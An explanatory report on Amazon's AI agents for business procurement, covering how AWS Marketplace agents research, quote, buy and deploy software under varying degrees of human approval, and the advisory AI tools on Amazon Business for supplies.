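# Amazon's AI agents for business purchasing: tasks, controls and adoption

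## How companies buy, and which parts of Amazon are involved

A buying agent is an AI program that selects products, places orders or pays on a buyer's behalf. In November 2026 Amazon opened AWS Marketplace, its online catalogue of other firms' software, data and services, to these agents. Shao (2026) reported in *Fortune* ("AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously") that a company can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person first. Amazon runs a separate store for physical supplies, Amazon Business, where it has been adding AI tools for the people who manage purchasing.

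Both stores serve organisations, which seldom buy the way a shopper does. A shopper picks a product and pays for it, but in a sizeable company different people do these two things, with several checks in between. An agent may take over some of the steps and leave the rest unchanged.

### One purchase, step by step

Procurement is the whole process by which an organisation buys, from stating a need to paying the supplier. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the Marketplace, gave Shao the example of a product manager who wants a company website. Its login page needs a sign-in service from an outside vendor such as Okta.

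The purchase starts with the product manager, who knows that customers must be able to log in but may not know which service to choose. The manager files a request that sets out what the software must do, how many users it must serve, and which budget the money should come from. For a small tool, an engineer often chooses the supplier after trying two or three products. For a large contract, a procurement officer, whose job is buying, invites several vendors to bid and negotiates the price.

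A sign-in service holds customers' names and passwords, so before anyone may use the product, the company's security team carries out a vendor security review, which checks how the vendor protects data. Adam Markowitz, the head of the compliance software firm Drata, told Shao that one review can mean checking a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements. The reviewers look for evidence in documents such as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the vendor's security controls. Meanwhile, lawyers read the licence and the contract to check, for instance, who pays if the vendor loses the data and whether the subscription renews automatically.

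Security reviews account for much of the waiting. Julia Chen, another AWS vice president, said a typical review takes eight to ten weeks in an interview with Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*. Chen was presenting a feature meant to shorten the review, so the estimate may be high. In a June 2026 survey by G2, a software review platform, 39% of the business software buyers who answered named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor, according to Shao. That figure doesn't show how long the reviews take.

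Next, the budget holder, the manager whose budget covers the purchase, decides whether the service is worth the money. Above a certain amount, a finance controller or an executive must also approve. Procurement or finance then issues a purchase order, a numbered document that commits the company to buy stated items at a stated price. The vendor delivers the service, which for software means opening an account and granting access, and the engineer confirms that it works. The vendor then sends an invoice. A clerk in accounts checks it against the purchase order and the record of delivery, and pays if all three match.

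Few purchases follow this sequence exactly. Many firms let staff use a company card for small sums, which combines the order, invoice and payment in one step. The steps also depend on what is being bought. A hospital buying a box of gloves doesn't need to check how the glove maker stores customer data, and one agreement with the supplier may cover thousands of later orders, so the remaining work is mostly approval and matching paperwork. Because the slow steps in buying software differ from those in buying supplies, an agent that speeds up one kind of purchase may do little for the other.

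### Why the person who asks does not approve

Accountants call this separation of duties. An employee who could both request and approve a purchase could order from a relative's firm or buy a laptop for home, and nobody else would notice before an audit. Separation also helps because the product manager benefits from a better sign-in service without feeling its cost, while the budget holder has to weigh it against everything else the money could buy.

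Some staff get around approval thresholds by splitting purchases. If orders above $1,000 need a signature, for example, an employee can place two $600 orders without one. Amazon's Spend Anomaly Monitoring, announced in November 2025, alerts administrators to split purchases that may avoid an approval threshold, as well as to excessive daily spending and orders in categories the company rarely buys from.

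Awkward software can also weaken the separation. Chen told Haranas that finance controllers, procurement officers, budget holders and legal reviewers usually have no AWS account, so they either wait for the IT department to give them access or let the technical team approve purchases on their behalf. When the technical team approves, the people who want the software may well be approving their own request. Since 30 November 2026, customers have not needed an AWS account to write Marketplace buying policies that set which purchases need review.

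A buying agent raises a similar problem, because a program that both picks a product and pays for it does the work of several people. Whether a person still approves the purchase depends on how much the company has delegated to the agent.

### Four degrees of delegation

In this report, an AI agent is a program built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A buying agent's tools might be a catalogue search, a purchase request form and a means of payment. There are four degrees of delegation, depending on which of these tools the agent may use and when.

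| Degree | What the agent does | What a person does | Example: the sign-in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | Searches, compares, answers questions | Chooses, orders and pays | The agent compares several services and their prices |
| The agent prepares an order | Also fills in the request or the basket | Checks the order and places it | The agent drafts an order for one service; the engineer submits it |
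| The agent buys after a person confirms | Also places the order and pays, once a person has agreed | Says yes or no to each purchase | The agent asks "buy this plan?" and completes the purchase on a yes |
| The agent buys alone under pre-authorisation | Completes the purchase without asking | Sets the limits beforehand and can read the records afterwards | The agent starts a free trial, then pays for a month |

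Preparing an order and buying after confirmation look alike to the approver, who sees the particular purchase in both cases. But unlike an agent that only drafts the order, one that also places it can select the wrong plan or number of users between confirmation and payment.

Letting an agent buy on its own is the larger change. Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for an agent to make a defined class of purchases. An autonomous purchase is one that the agent then completes without a person approving it individually. The approver still makes a decision, but it covers a class of purchases that nobody has yet made, and its quality depends on how well the approver foresees what the agent will find to buy.

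How much an agent does alone can vary by purchase. The same agent might buy a small data set by itself but bring a long contract to a director. Yanchyshyn told Shao that each company decides, and can require a human handoff for every purchase or name categories in which agents buy "100% independently". Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at the compliance firm Vanta, expects agents to make more of the small, high-volume purchases by themselves, and a person to stay involved in any deal of seven figures or more.

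Amazon's announcements describe agents with different degrees of autonomy. Chen told Haranas that checkout in Agent Mode, the Marketplace's conversational interface for finding and buying products, works "with a human confirmation". Yanchyshyn's example of the free trial and the paid month includes no such confirmation.

All four degrees describe only the purchase itself, not the checks around it. Shao points out that a company can let an agent buy a tool and still require its IT team to examine how the vendor handles company data. Procurement can therefore take weeks even when an agent makes the purchase autonomously.

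### Three Amazon businesses

Two of the three businesses relevant here, AWS Marketplace and AgentCore, belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's net sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, to an annualised rate of $184 billion, but most of what follows concerns small parts of AWS.

**AWS Marketplace** sells products that other firms make. It appeals to procurement departments partly because it simplifies paperwork. A company's lawyers can accept AWS's standard contract terms once and then apply them to thousands of products. AWS also offers private offers with negotiated prices, and bills purchases together with the company's other AWS charges. The Marketplace shortened the legal check and invoice steps described above well before any agent could buy there.

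AWS Marketplace had more than 30,000 public listings from 6,000 sellers and more than 3 million subscriptions in late 2025, according to the latest broad count, in Constellation Research's *AWS Marketplace adds solutions-based offers, Agent Mode* (2025). Over 99% of the 1,000 largest AWS customers held at least one subscription. These counts do not measure sales, but the Marketplace's lifetime sales must exceed $3 billion, probably by a wide margin, because Constellation Research named Salesforce, Databricks and CrowdStrike among the vendors that had each sold more than $1 billion through it.

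Agents can both buy on the Marketplace and be sold there. In July 2025 AWS added a category for AI agents and agent tools that customers can buy from other firms (AWS, 2025). *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026), part of a series that the news site SiliconANGLE produces with AWS, reports that AWS expected 50 partners in the category at launch and got 900, and that it had passed 3,400 listings by July 2026. These listings need not have anything to do with purchasing. For example, a company might buy an agent that answers customer emails.

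The only available measure of agents on the buyer's side is how many searches they start. Ruba Borno, an AWS vice president, said that agents were starting hundreds of thousands of software searches a month, up from about 40,000 a few months earlier, as the Chinese news service 格隆汇 reported in *AWS上线智能体购软功能后AI采购兴起，前置部署工程师需求暴涨* (2026). Research by agents is growing fast, but these figures don't count purchases, and one agent can run many searches for a single product that a person may or may not then buy.

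**Amazon Business** is the store for physical goods, such as office, cleaning and IT supplies, laboratory beakers, welding equipment and food for the break room. It opened in the United States in 2015 and now operates in 11 countries. In July 2026 Amazon said the store had more than 11 million organisations as customers and annualised gross sales of $60 billion in the second quarter. The annualised figure scales one quarter up to a full year, so customers spent about $15 billion in those three months. Gross sales include sales by independent sellers, and Amazon keeps only part of that money, so the $60 billion is not directly comparable with the $184 billion for AWS.

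Amazon Business's annualized gross sales took a little over three years to grow from over $35 billion to over $60 billion, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon Business Surpasses $60B in Annualized Gross Sales. Here's What to Know*. Amazon was still giving the outdated $35 billion figure in November 2025, so comparing its two announcements makes it look as if sales rose 70% in eight months.

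Many large customers start their orders outside Amazon's site. Amazon Business connects to more than 300 external systems, including the e-procurement software companies use to file requests and route approvals.

AWS describes **AgentCore** (Amazon Bedrock AgentCore) as a platform to build, deploy and operate agents (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2025). It is not a store, and its users are software developers, who may have no contact with the procurement department. Its payment feature, AgentCore payments, lets their agents pay for things within limits that the platform enforces. For example, a financial analysis agent could buy access to stock exchange data, and a coding agent might subscribe to a development tool (SiliconANGLE, *AWS adds agentic payment features to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

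It is hard to tell how many customers use AgentCore. AgentCore is part of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's wider service for building on AI models, which had more than 225,000 active customers in August 2026, according to AWS's *What landed for AI builders in August 2026* (2026). AWS could readily offer AgentCore to those customers, but far fewer may use it, and fewer still may have agents that pay for anything.

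Since 30 November 2026, developers have been able to connect agents built with AgentCore to AWS Marketplace. The agents can buy selected products there through x402, an open protocol in which a web service requests payment and a program pays in the same exchange. Haranas reported that the charge goes on the company's existing AWS bill, under the budgets and controls its finance team already uses.

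### The launches in order

- 16 July 2025: AWS begins to list other firms' AI agents and agent tools on AWS Marketplace.
- 12 November 2025: Amazon launches the Amazon Business Assistant, a conversational helper for business buyers.
- 30 November 2025: AWS (2025) introduces Agent Mode on AWS Marketplace.
- 7 May 2026: AWS releases AgentCore payments as a preview, with *Agents that transact* (2026).
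- 18 August 2026: AWS opens the payment feature to all customers, with *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).
- 27 October 2026: Amazon Business brings out Value Intelligence, which puts figures on savings and compliance, and an updated Assistant, as PYMNTS reported in *Amazon Business Debuts New Procurement Tools* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Shao reports the Marketplace buying agents, with budgets and pre-authorisation.
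- 30 November 2026: AWS announces agent purchases through x402, and card checkout without an AWS account, at its re:Invent conference in Las Vegas.

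## What the agents do on AWS Marketplace

On 19 November 2026 AWS released a suite of AI agents that help with each stage of a software purchase, from describing the need to setting up the product. A company can use them for one task, such as comparing databases, or let an agent handle a small purchase through to payment. In July, Matt Yanchyshyn was still describing agents mainly as research tools. *Enterprise agents drive AI growth in AWS Marketplace* (Albertson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we're getting pretty close" to agents that make purchases.

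Yanchyshyn's argument for the launch, as he told Shao, is that AI tools can change from one week to the next and "People can't wait three months to get access to the latest one". But weekly changes also make a product's last security review go out of date sooner, which is a reason to check products more often.

Before a purchase, an agent only produces information, which a person can ignore. Buying a product commits the company's money, and setting it up changes the company's systems.

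| Task | Input | Output | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | A short description or an uploaded document | A list of what the product must do | The agent advises |
| Recommending and comparing | The requirements | A shortlist, a comparison table, a purchasing proposal | The agent advises, and drafts the case for approval |
| Explaining price and licence | A product and the buyer's questions | Answers on price, permitted use and purchase orders | The agent advises |
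| Reviewing contract terms | The seller's terms | Answers about the terms; AWS has given little detail | The agent advises |
| Checking the vendor's security | The buyer's security requirements and the vendor's documents | A finding on each requirement, with a quotation | The agent advises; a reviewer can check each finding |
| Buying | A product, a plan and a quantity | An agreement with the seller, or a single paid use | The agent buys after a person confirms, or alone, depending on the route |
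| Setting up | The product and access to the buyer's AWS account | A working installation | The agent acts; AWS has not said what a person must approve |

### From a short description to a shortlist

A buyer can start in Agent Mode by describing a need in ordinary language. AWS has also let buyers upload a requirements document since the first version, in November 2025. Agent Mode then asks questions to get any missing details. Yanchyshyn told Shao that buyers used to type "database" into a search box, but now they describe what they want to build, and an agent turns the short prompt into a long list of requirements.

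For a login page, the list of requirements might cover the number of users, two-step login and the country where the vendor stores passwords. A product manager who has never bought a sign-in service will struggle to notice what the list leaves out. If it omits a company rule that customer data must stay in Europe, the shortlist can be useless even if every later comparison is accurate.

Agent Mode compares the requirements with AWS's data, security and compliance records, information about vendors, and live web pages. It can recommend software, consulting work, data, other AI agents, or a package that combines several sellers' products. AWS had more than 60 such packages in late 2025. The November 2026 update added a category for data, which AWS says agents increasingly use. For example, an agent assessing whether to invest in a start-up could buy funding data from Crunchbase.

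The results include a side-by-side table, which changes as the buyer adds or drops requirements. According to Haranas, Agent Mode now also shows "partner perspectives", in which AWS's partner firms explain how a product works for a particular industry or use. Once the buyer has a favourite, Agent Mode can write a purchasing proposal for the people who must approve the purchase.

Companies can do the same research from an outside AI assistant. It connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for assistants to use external tools. AWS offers a ready-made connector for Anthropic's Claude, and other programs can connect without logging in. The assistant gets six tools:

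- one fetches instructions for writing a report;
- one searches the catalogue, with up to ten queries at a time;
- one looks up a product's prices, reviews, security certificates and rank in its category;
- one finds related products;
- one researches a product on the web, including its limitations and competitors, and cites its sources;
- one sends feedback to AWS.

None of the six can buy anything. The product lookup returns links that the user can follow to buy the product, start a trial, request a demonstration or ask for a custom price.

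An assistant can use these tools to write a ranked list of recommendations, a comparison, or an evaluation of one product. One of AWS's sample requests for an evaluation is "justify purchasing New Relic to my CTO". Someone who makes that request has already chosen the product and wants arguments for it, so an approver who receives an evaluation may want to ask what the agent was told to write.

### Price, licence and contract terms

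When a buyer has a product in mind, a new checkout assistant answers questions about how the seller prices it, what the licence allows and whether the company may need a purchase order. The buyer needs a quote for an exact price. In May, AWS (2026) opened the Agreements API, which lets a company's own software request and accept quotes. The software submits the product, the number of users and the length of the agreement, and receives the expected charges over the full term.

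The agent has to supply the quantities itself. If it picks the right product but asks for 500 users instead of 50, it will get an accurate quote for the wrong number of users. A quote can't set the total for pay-as-you-go products, because their cost depends on later use.

Agents can also obtain some custom prices. Before November 2025, a buyer who wanted one had to contact the seller's sales team and go through several rounds of talks. With express private offers, which AWS (2025) introduced that month, the buyer answers a few questions and receives an offer within minutes. AWS calculates the offer from terms the seller set in advance, so there is no bargaining. Sellers choose whether to take part, and AWS presented the feature as a way to free their sales teams for complex deals. The largest contracts will therefore probably still involve people on both sides.

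Less is known about how the agents review contracts. Shao reported that the new tools cover contract terms, but the only example was the checkout assistant's answers about the licence. Explaining a licence is a much smaller task than deciding whether the company can accept a cap on the vendor's liability, as a lawyer would.

AWS tells buyers that when they buy a product on the Marketplace, they accept its price terms and the seller's licence agreement. The purchase binds the company to these terms even if no one has read them. The contract is with the seller, and AWS is not a party to it.

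Several of the terms that matter most are settings that a program fills in when it buys. They appear in AWS's *Work with the Agreement API as a buyer*, a guide for developers:

- **Renewal.** Where the seller offers renewal, the buyer must switch automatic renewal on or off. A renewed agreement follows the seller's latest version of the offer, so its terms may differ from those the agent originally accepted.
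- **Price changes.** A seller can raise a pay-as-you-go price, but the increase takes effect only 90 days after the buyer is notified. Cuts apply immediately.
- **Payment requests.** Under some agreements the seller bills as work proceeds. The buyer can insist on approving each request, or let requests go through automatically after a set time, such as ten days. With the automatic setting, the company pays if nobody looks.
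- **Cancellation.** The buyer can cancel a usage-based agreement directly. To end any other kind, it has to ask the seller.

A company could reduce its legal work by telling its agents to favour products sold under AWS's standard contract, which its lawyers may already have accepted. The MCP product lookup shows which products support that contract. The company would have fewer products to choose from but would avoid reading a new contract for each small tool.

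### Checking the vendor's security

A manual vendor security review is mostly correspondence. The buyer sends a questionnaire, the vendor answers, and the reviewer writes back to ask for a missing document or a clearer reply. Adam Markowitz of Drata told Shao that the 50 to 60 requirements in a review might come from a 100-line questionnaire. For example, the vendor might have to encrypt stored passwords and promptly close the accounts of employees who leave. He said the lists are growing because nearly every vendor now uses AI and security teams have new criteria for it.

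To check the same requirements, an AI agent first collects the documents that the vendor shares, such as a SOC 2 report. For each requirement, it searches them for evidence, reaches a conclusion, and quotes the passage that supports it. On departing employees, for instance, it might quote the auditor's finding that the vendor had closed every sampled account within one day. The reviewer can read the quote and agree or disagree without searching the report.

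Quotations make it easy for a reviewer to spot irrelevant evidence, such as a passage about office laptops quoted to show that a vendor encrypts passwords. Omissions are much harder to catch. If page 12 of a report describes a control and page 80 records that it failed in March, an agent that quotes only page 12 misleads the reviewer even though the quotation is accurate. A company could test for omissions by giving the agent old reports in which its own staff had already found exceptions.

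#### What Drata and Vanta do

Drata and Vanta sell software that collects evidence about a company's security. Vendors use it to run a trust centre, a web page where customers can find the vendor's certificates and other security documents. AWS links to these trust centres from Marketplace listings so buyers can see the evidence before purchasing. Drata also sells a tool for buyers, which it says evaluates other firms' evidence against defined criteria and produces assessments autonomously.

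AWS is working with Drata and Vanta so that buyers can review vendors' records directly in the Marketplace. Agent Mode also has a compliance feature meant to shorten the review, but neither Shao nor Haranas reported whether it runs on Drata's technology, Vanta's or AWS's own. AWS introduced an earlier form of risk assessment, called Vendor Insights, in July 2022. An agent can now read the evidence and compare it with the buyer's own list.

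The agent can work quickly only if the vendor's documents are available. During a pilot, more than 50 Drata customers linked their trust centres to their Marketplace listings, according to Digitalisation World's *Drata and AWS collaborate*. That is about 1% of the Marketplace's 6,000 sellers in late 2025. The count excludes Vanta's customers and any sellers that joined later. If a vendor has no trust centre, someone still has to ask for the documents and wait for them.

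#### From ten weeks to minutes

Markowitz said that an agent reduces the weeks of emails and spreadsheets to minutes. Comparing this with Julia Chen's estimate of eight to ten weeks for a typical review overstates the saving, because the two figures measure different things. Even if a reviewer spent half an hour on each of 60 requirements, the work would take 30 hours, less than one working week. Most of the eight to ten weeks must therefore be spent waiting for the vendor to reply or for a reviewer to become free.

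An agent can eliminate the wait for documents that are already online, but it can't answer questions the documents don't cover. If one overworked security officer has to approve its findings, they may still wait in the same queue as before. Companies will probably gain most if they decide simple cases, such as whether to buy a drawing tool that never handles customer data, on the agent's report alone.

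In G2's June 2026 survey, 39% of respondents said security reviews were the main cause of delay after they had picked a vendor, which gives some idea of how many buyers would benefit from faster reviews. Shao did not give the number of respondents, their countries or the size of their companies, so it is unclear how well the result applies to large firms, which tend to have the longest reviews. If the figure is accurate, faster reviews would not remove the main cause of delay for the other 61%.

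#### Evidence that the vendor chose to share

One objection is that the agent reads only what the vendor chooses to publish, and a vendor with a weak record has an incentive to show its certificates and leave out its failures. Vanta also promotes the trust centres to Marketplace sellers as a way to get onto buyers' shortlists and close deals faster.

Human reviewers depend on the vendor just as much. A questionnaire consists entirely of the vendor's own answers, and software may now both write and read them, since Drata also sells a tool that generates replies to security questionnaires. A SOC 2 report is better evidence because an outside auditor has tested the controls. But the vendor pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit covers, and a clean report on one product is little evidence about another that the same vendor launched last month.

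The objection therefore applies to any document review, whether a person or an agent does it. Agents may make the problem worse in one respect. A reviewer who emails a vendor for weeks may notice that it keeps avoiding a question, while an agent that reads a finished set of documents has no such exchange to learn from. A company can compensate by having the agent search news reports for past breaches and list the requirements for which it found no evidence. For a service that will hold customers' passwords, a person should also ask the vendor directly about anything on that list.

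### Buying, with or without a person's confirmation

AWS Marketplace offers agents more than one way to buy, so two AWS vice presidents can both be right even though their descriptions of the purchase seem to conflict. Yanchyshyn told Shao about agents buying "100% independently", and Chen told Haranas about an Agent Mode checkout "with a human confirmation".

| Route | What an agent can buy | Where | Does a person confirm each purchase? |
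|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Mode checkout | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, according to Chen |
| Agreements API | Products with an offer that the company's account can accept | The service runs in AWS's US East (N. Virginia) region | AWS's guide includes no such step |
| x402, through AgentCore payments | Products whose sellers have added support for x402 | Not specified | No; the agent pays within limits set beforehand |
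| Outside assistant, through MCP | Nothing; it only supplies links | Not applicable | A person makes the purchase |

Creating an agreement through the Agreements API takes two requests. The first produces a quote, and the second accepts it before it expires. A company can program its software to hold the quote until a manager approves it. AWS doesn't require this, but it does require an administrator to give the program permission to buy. In its announcement, AWS presented the interface as a tool for procurement systems and partners' own storefronts and didn't mention AI agents, but an agent can send the two requests like any other program. The N. Virginia region named in the announcement is a group of data centres, so naming it doesn't in itself exclude buyers in other countries.

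The x402 route is narrower. A seller must register with the Marketplace, pass the usual review and add AWS's x402 software before an agent can buy its product. Developers must then connect their agent to the catalogue and to AWS's payment feature for agents that pay on their own. Purchases can be very small, such as a single request for data.

It isn't clear which route Yanchyshyn meant. It may have been the Agreements API, which was already available when Shao's article appeared and could complete a purchase without a person. Yanchyshyn may instead have meant Marketplace purchases through x402, which AWS announced on 30 November, eleven days after the article, or a setting in Agent Mode that AWS has not described publicly. Chen's remark doesn't clarify this, because Chen mentioned the human confirmation but then added that the checkout "actually allows agents to buy".

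For now, a buyer who uses Agent Mode should expect to confirm each purchase, and a company that wants unattended purchases will probably need developers to build that capability. Neither executive listed the products or countries that Agent Mode checkout covers. Haranas reported that a separate option, express checkout, is limited to customers in the United States. It lets people without an AWS account buy selected software with a card.

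Since May 2022, AWS has automatically approved orders that companies place through their e-procurement software if the product is free or the company already holds a licence for it. Such rules are easy to accept when the buyer pays nothing. The new agents extend purchasing without individual approval to products that cost money.

### Setting up the product

After the purchase, an agent can install the product. Chen described a deployment feature that plans the installation to suit the buyer and carries it out in the buyer's AWS environment (its servers, storage and settings). A monitoring product, for example, needs permission to read each server's activity records, a place to store them and a list of people to alert.

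AWS had already automated parts of this work. Since 2021, a feature called Quick Launch has shortened the set-up of some container products (ready-packaged software), and since 2023 it has done the same for some online services. In November 2025, AWS added temporary delegation, which lets a buyer give a seller temporary access to the buyer's AWS account to install a product. The buyer can see and control what the seller does. An agent that also chooses the settings could save an engineer's time, but only for supported products. AWS has ready-made installations for many kinds of software that run inside a customer's account, but for only some online services.

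Neither Chen nor Yanchyshyn said whether a person must approve the plan before the agent carries it out. Approval matters more here than for many purchases because a product's price doesn't indicate how much damage it can do. A tool that costs $20 a month may require access to the whole customer database. A spending limit would not block it, so a company needs separate rules for what an agent may connect to its systems.

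### The sign-in service, from request to prototype

Yanchyshyn's example of the company website shows how these tasks fit together. It is hypothetical, but AWS's documentation makes it possible to work out how an agent could carry it out through the Agreements API:

1. A product manager asks an agent to build the website. The agent recognises that the login page needs a sign-in service and lists the requirements.
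2. It searches the Marketplace, compares several services, and keeps those that offer a free trial.
3. It requests a quote for the trial of one service and accepts it. AWS allows each buyer only one free trial per product, so the request fails if the company has used its trial before.
4. It obtains a registration token, a code that is valid for 30 minutes, and uses it to open an account with the vendor.
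5. It builds the login page and tests it with invented users.
6. If the page works, it accepts a pay-as-you-go agreement so that the prototype can run for a month. The company can cancel this agreement without asking the seller.

Before the November launch, Shao wrote, the agent might have had to stop at the third step until someone approved the purchase. "You shouldn't have to approve that," Yanchyshyn said. Waiting for approval from a product manager who doesn't know the services adds delay but no knowledge. The sums are also small, and a test with invented users puts no customer's password at risk.

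The argument is strong for the trial but weaker for what follows. Once the website depends on one sign-in service, replacing it means rewriting the login page and, if real customers have registered, moving their accounts. A one-month purchase can in effect decide a contract that lasts for years, and the people who would have reviewed that contract may see it only once switching is expensive. With pay-as-you-go pricing, the monthly bill also has no built-in limit if the prototype attracts unexpected traffic.

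A company could keep most of the speed and avoid much of this risk by letting the agent start trials freely but requiring a security review and a person's approval before the first real customer logs in. It could also have the agent build a version of the page with each of two or three services. An engineer may not have time to test several products properly, but an agent can easily repeat the work and report how each one performed, which would give the company evidence for its decision that many software buyers never get.

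### AWS's time-saving figures

Chen told Haranas that buyers report 70% faster discovery and a 60% cut in procurement time with AWS Marketplace. AWS supplied these figures about its own store, and Haranas's article cites no survey, gives no number of buyers and doesn't identify what they compared the Marketplace with. The figures cover use of the Marketplace in general, and Chen quoted them on the day AWS announced several of the new features, so they can't measure what those features save.

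The first figure is also ambiguous. A ten-day search would take about six days if search speed rose by 70%, but three if search time fell by 70%.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with Chen's own estimate for security reviews. A purchase that includes an eight-week review takes at least eight weeks in total, so a 60% saving would mean that it previously took at least 20 weeks. Some large contracts may take that long, but the 60% more likely comes mainly from purchases that need no full review, or from buyers whose reviews had also become shorter.

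A year earlier, an AWS post said that customers who deploy products through the Marketplace get to market 30% faster than with "traditional go-to-market methods". That post doesn't cite a study either, and its figure is for something different, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether the Marketplace has become faster. A company that wants to know how much time an agent saves could time its own purchases, from the first request to the first day of use, and compare similar products bought with and without an agent. It would also need to count the products it abandoned within a few months, because buying the wrong tool quickly doesn't save time.

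## What Amazon Business automates for everyday supplies

The AI tools Amazon has described for Amazon Business mostly advise buyers, while AWS Marketplace agents can now buy software within a company's budget. The Amazon Business tools explain account settings, look for savings and flag unusual orders. To receive supplies without someone placing each order, a company has to use a fixed delivery schedule or connect its own software to the store.

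### Small orders from many employees

A company needs printer paper every month, whereas it may choose a sign-in service only once in several years. Amazon Business's 11 million customers spend an average of roughly $5,500 a year each, based on annualised gross sales of $60 billion. That is far less than one large software contract. Spending varies widely because the customers range from one-person firms to 97 of the 100 largest US companies, according to Amazon. In a big firm, hundreds of employees may place orders, and many order too rarely to remember the purchasing rules.

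Amazon Business lets administrators build those rules into the store with Guided Buying, a feature for marking categories or sellers as preferred, restricted or blocked. According to Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals*, a page for UK customers, the store steers employees towards preferred items and prevents them from buying anything in a blocked category. Employees can start an order for a restricted item, but an approver has to review it.

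The approver can depend on who is ordering and for what. Amazon Business' *Tailor for your business* explains that a company can have employees enter details such as their location and department at checkout, and the store uses the answers to send the order to the right approver. For example, an order from a warehouse in Leeds can go to the manager there. None of this needs AI, since an administrator writes every rule in advance.

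### What the AI tools do

Amazon announced three AI tools in November 2025 at Reshape, Amazon Business's annual conference for procurement managers. It announced a fourth, Value Intelligence, on the first day of Reshape 2026. Users can chat only with the Assistant; the other three are analytics tools. All four have the same level of delegation because a person still makes every purchase.

| Tool | What it does | What a person still does | Degree of delegation |
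|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Business Assistant | Answers questions about settings, orders and pending approvals | Changes the settings, places and approves orders | The agent advises |
| Savings Insights | Suggests cheaper ways to buy what the company already buys | Decides whether to switch, and places the order | The tool advises |
| Spend Anomaly Monitoring | Alerts administrators to unusual purchases | Investigates | The tool advises, after the purchase |
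| Value Intelligence | Puts figures on savings, efficiency and compliance | Interprets the figures | The tool advises |

#### The Assistant

The Assistant began as a guide to the store's features, although Amazon had promised tools that would "automate routine tasks" in its launch announcement. *Say hello to Amazon Business Assistant* (Hawthorne, 2025) gave sample questions such as how to set up approval workflows or recurring deliveries. In May 2026, Amazon added answers about the customer's own orders (Amazon Business, 2026). An office manager waiting for toner can now ask who is reviewing the order and follow up with that person.

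In those two posts, Amazon doesn't list placing, changing or repeating orders among the Assistant's abilities. The Assistant doesn't seem to change settings either. A manager who asks how to set a spending limit gets step-by-step instructions for doing it manually. The chat window appears on the account's settings pages, and in May it was available only on computers in the United States. Amazon's October 2026 update to the Assistant may have added the ability to handle some of these orders or settings.

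Amazon sends business customers who want product advice to a different assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which also serves consumers. They can ask it which office chairs under $300 are best or how two laptops compare for video calls. Amazon calls the assistant "agentic", but Amazon's description for business customers covers only research and comparison.

#### Savings and unusual spending

Savings Insights examines a company's past orders, price patterns and account settings. It points out discounts for larger quantities, bigger packs, lower prices from the same seller, and products that would cost less on a regular delivery plan. Amazon executives also said it can show when purchases in a category are drifting from a negotiated contract, the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

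Someone still has to judge whether each suggestion makes sense. A bigger pack has a lower unit price but costs more upfront, and a small office may never use it all. All four options in Amazon's launch announcement keep the purchase on Amazon, so a procurement manager has to check separately whether a local supplier is cheaper.

Spend Anomaly Monitoring flags unusual spending, including split orders and irregular repurchases, such as a second projector for a room that got one last month. Amazon said the tool lets administrators monitor spending "without implementing restrictive controls". It suits companies that would rather trust employees and investigate the exceptions. But an alert can't prevent the purchase it flags, so a buying agent connected to a company's account could place many bad orders before an administrator read the first alert.

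Value Intelligence could help a procurement manager defend the department's budget, but the usefulness of its savings figure depends on the price Amazon compares against. In its existing savings reports, Amazon Business calculates savings against the prices buyers see while purchasing, and counts coupons, quantity discounts and regular-delivery discounts. If Value Intelligence works the same way, a $5 saving on a box of paper means $5 less than the price shown on Amazon, and another shop may still sell the same box for less.

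#### Tools for factories and utilities

Amazon and the consulting firm Deloitte developed two more tools, which come closer to deciding what a company needs. One uses AI agents to predict when a manufacturer will run short of parts, then recommends a remedy, such as moving stock from another plant or paying for faster shipping. Amazon planned to offer it to selected manufacturers in early 2026. The other tool forecasts when an electricity utility must replace equipment and shares the dates with Amazon Business so that replacements can arrive quickly. Amazon says plant managers still manage the orders themselves.

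#### Launches in Europe

European customers got some AI features later than American customers. Amazon Business introduced AI features in Spain in July 2026 for members of Prime Business, its membership programme, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Business Brings AI Spend Visibility Tools to Spanish Procurement Teams* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon Business's announcement marking ten years in Germany presented AI tools as help with everyday purchasing.

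Alexa for Shopping reached Germany and Austria on 12 November, about a year after its American launch. It compares products, shows how prices have changed and fills a basket from past orders, according to Retail-News' *Amazon startet KI-Einkaufsassistenten in Deutschland und Österreich* (2026). Filling a basket goes beyond advice and would suit repeat business orders well, but Amazon introduced the assistant as a consumer service.

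### Three ways to reorder

The simplest way to automate a repeat purchase is to schedule it. With Subscribe & Save, Amazon's regular-delivery plan, a customer picks a product, a quantity and an interval, and the deliveries continue until someone changes them. No one approves each delivery, so the schedule is a form of pre-authorisation. Running it requires no judgement because the customer has already made the decisions.

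Amazon also offers a service in which its Restock technicians monitor and refill lockers of equipment, such as hard hats and radios, at some US sites, according to Rogers (2025) in *Tech Premiere*.

A company can also have its own software place orders by rule, for example whenever a storeroom has fewer than five boxes left. Through the interface described in Amazon Business' *Ordering API overview*, the software submits the product, quantity, delivery address, payment method and expected price. The company can set safeguards, such as rejecting any item that costs over 20% more than expected. Developers can run the same request in a trial mode that returns the tax and shipping charges without placing an order. Since March 2026, software has also been able to fill a basket and estimate its total cost, which suits companies that want a person to place the order.

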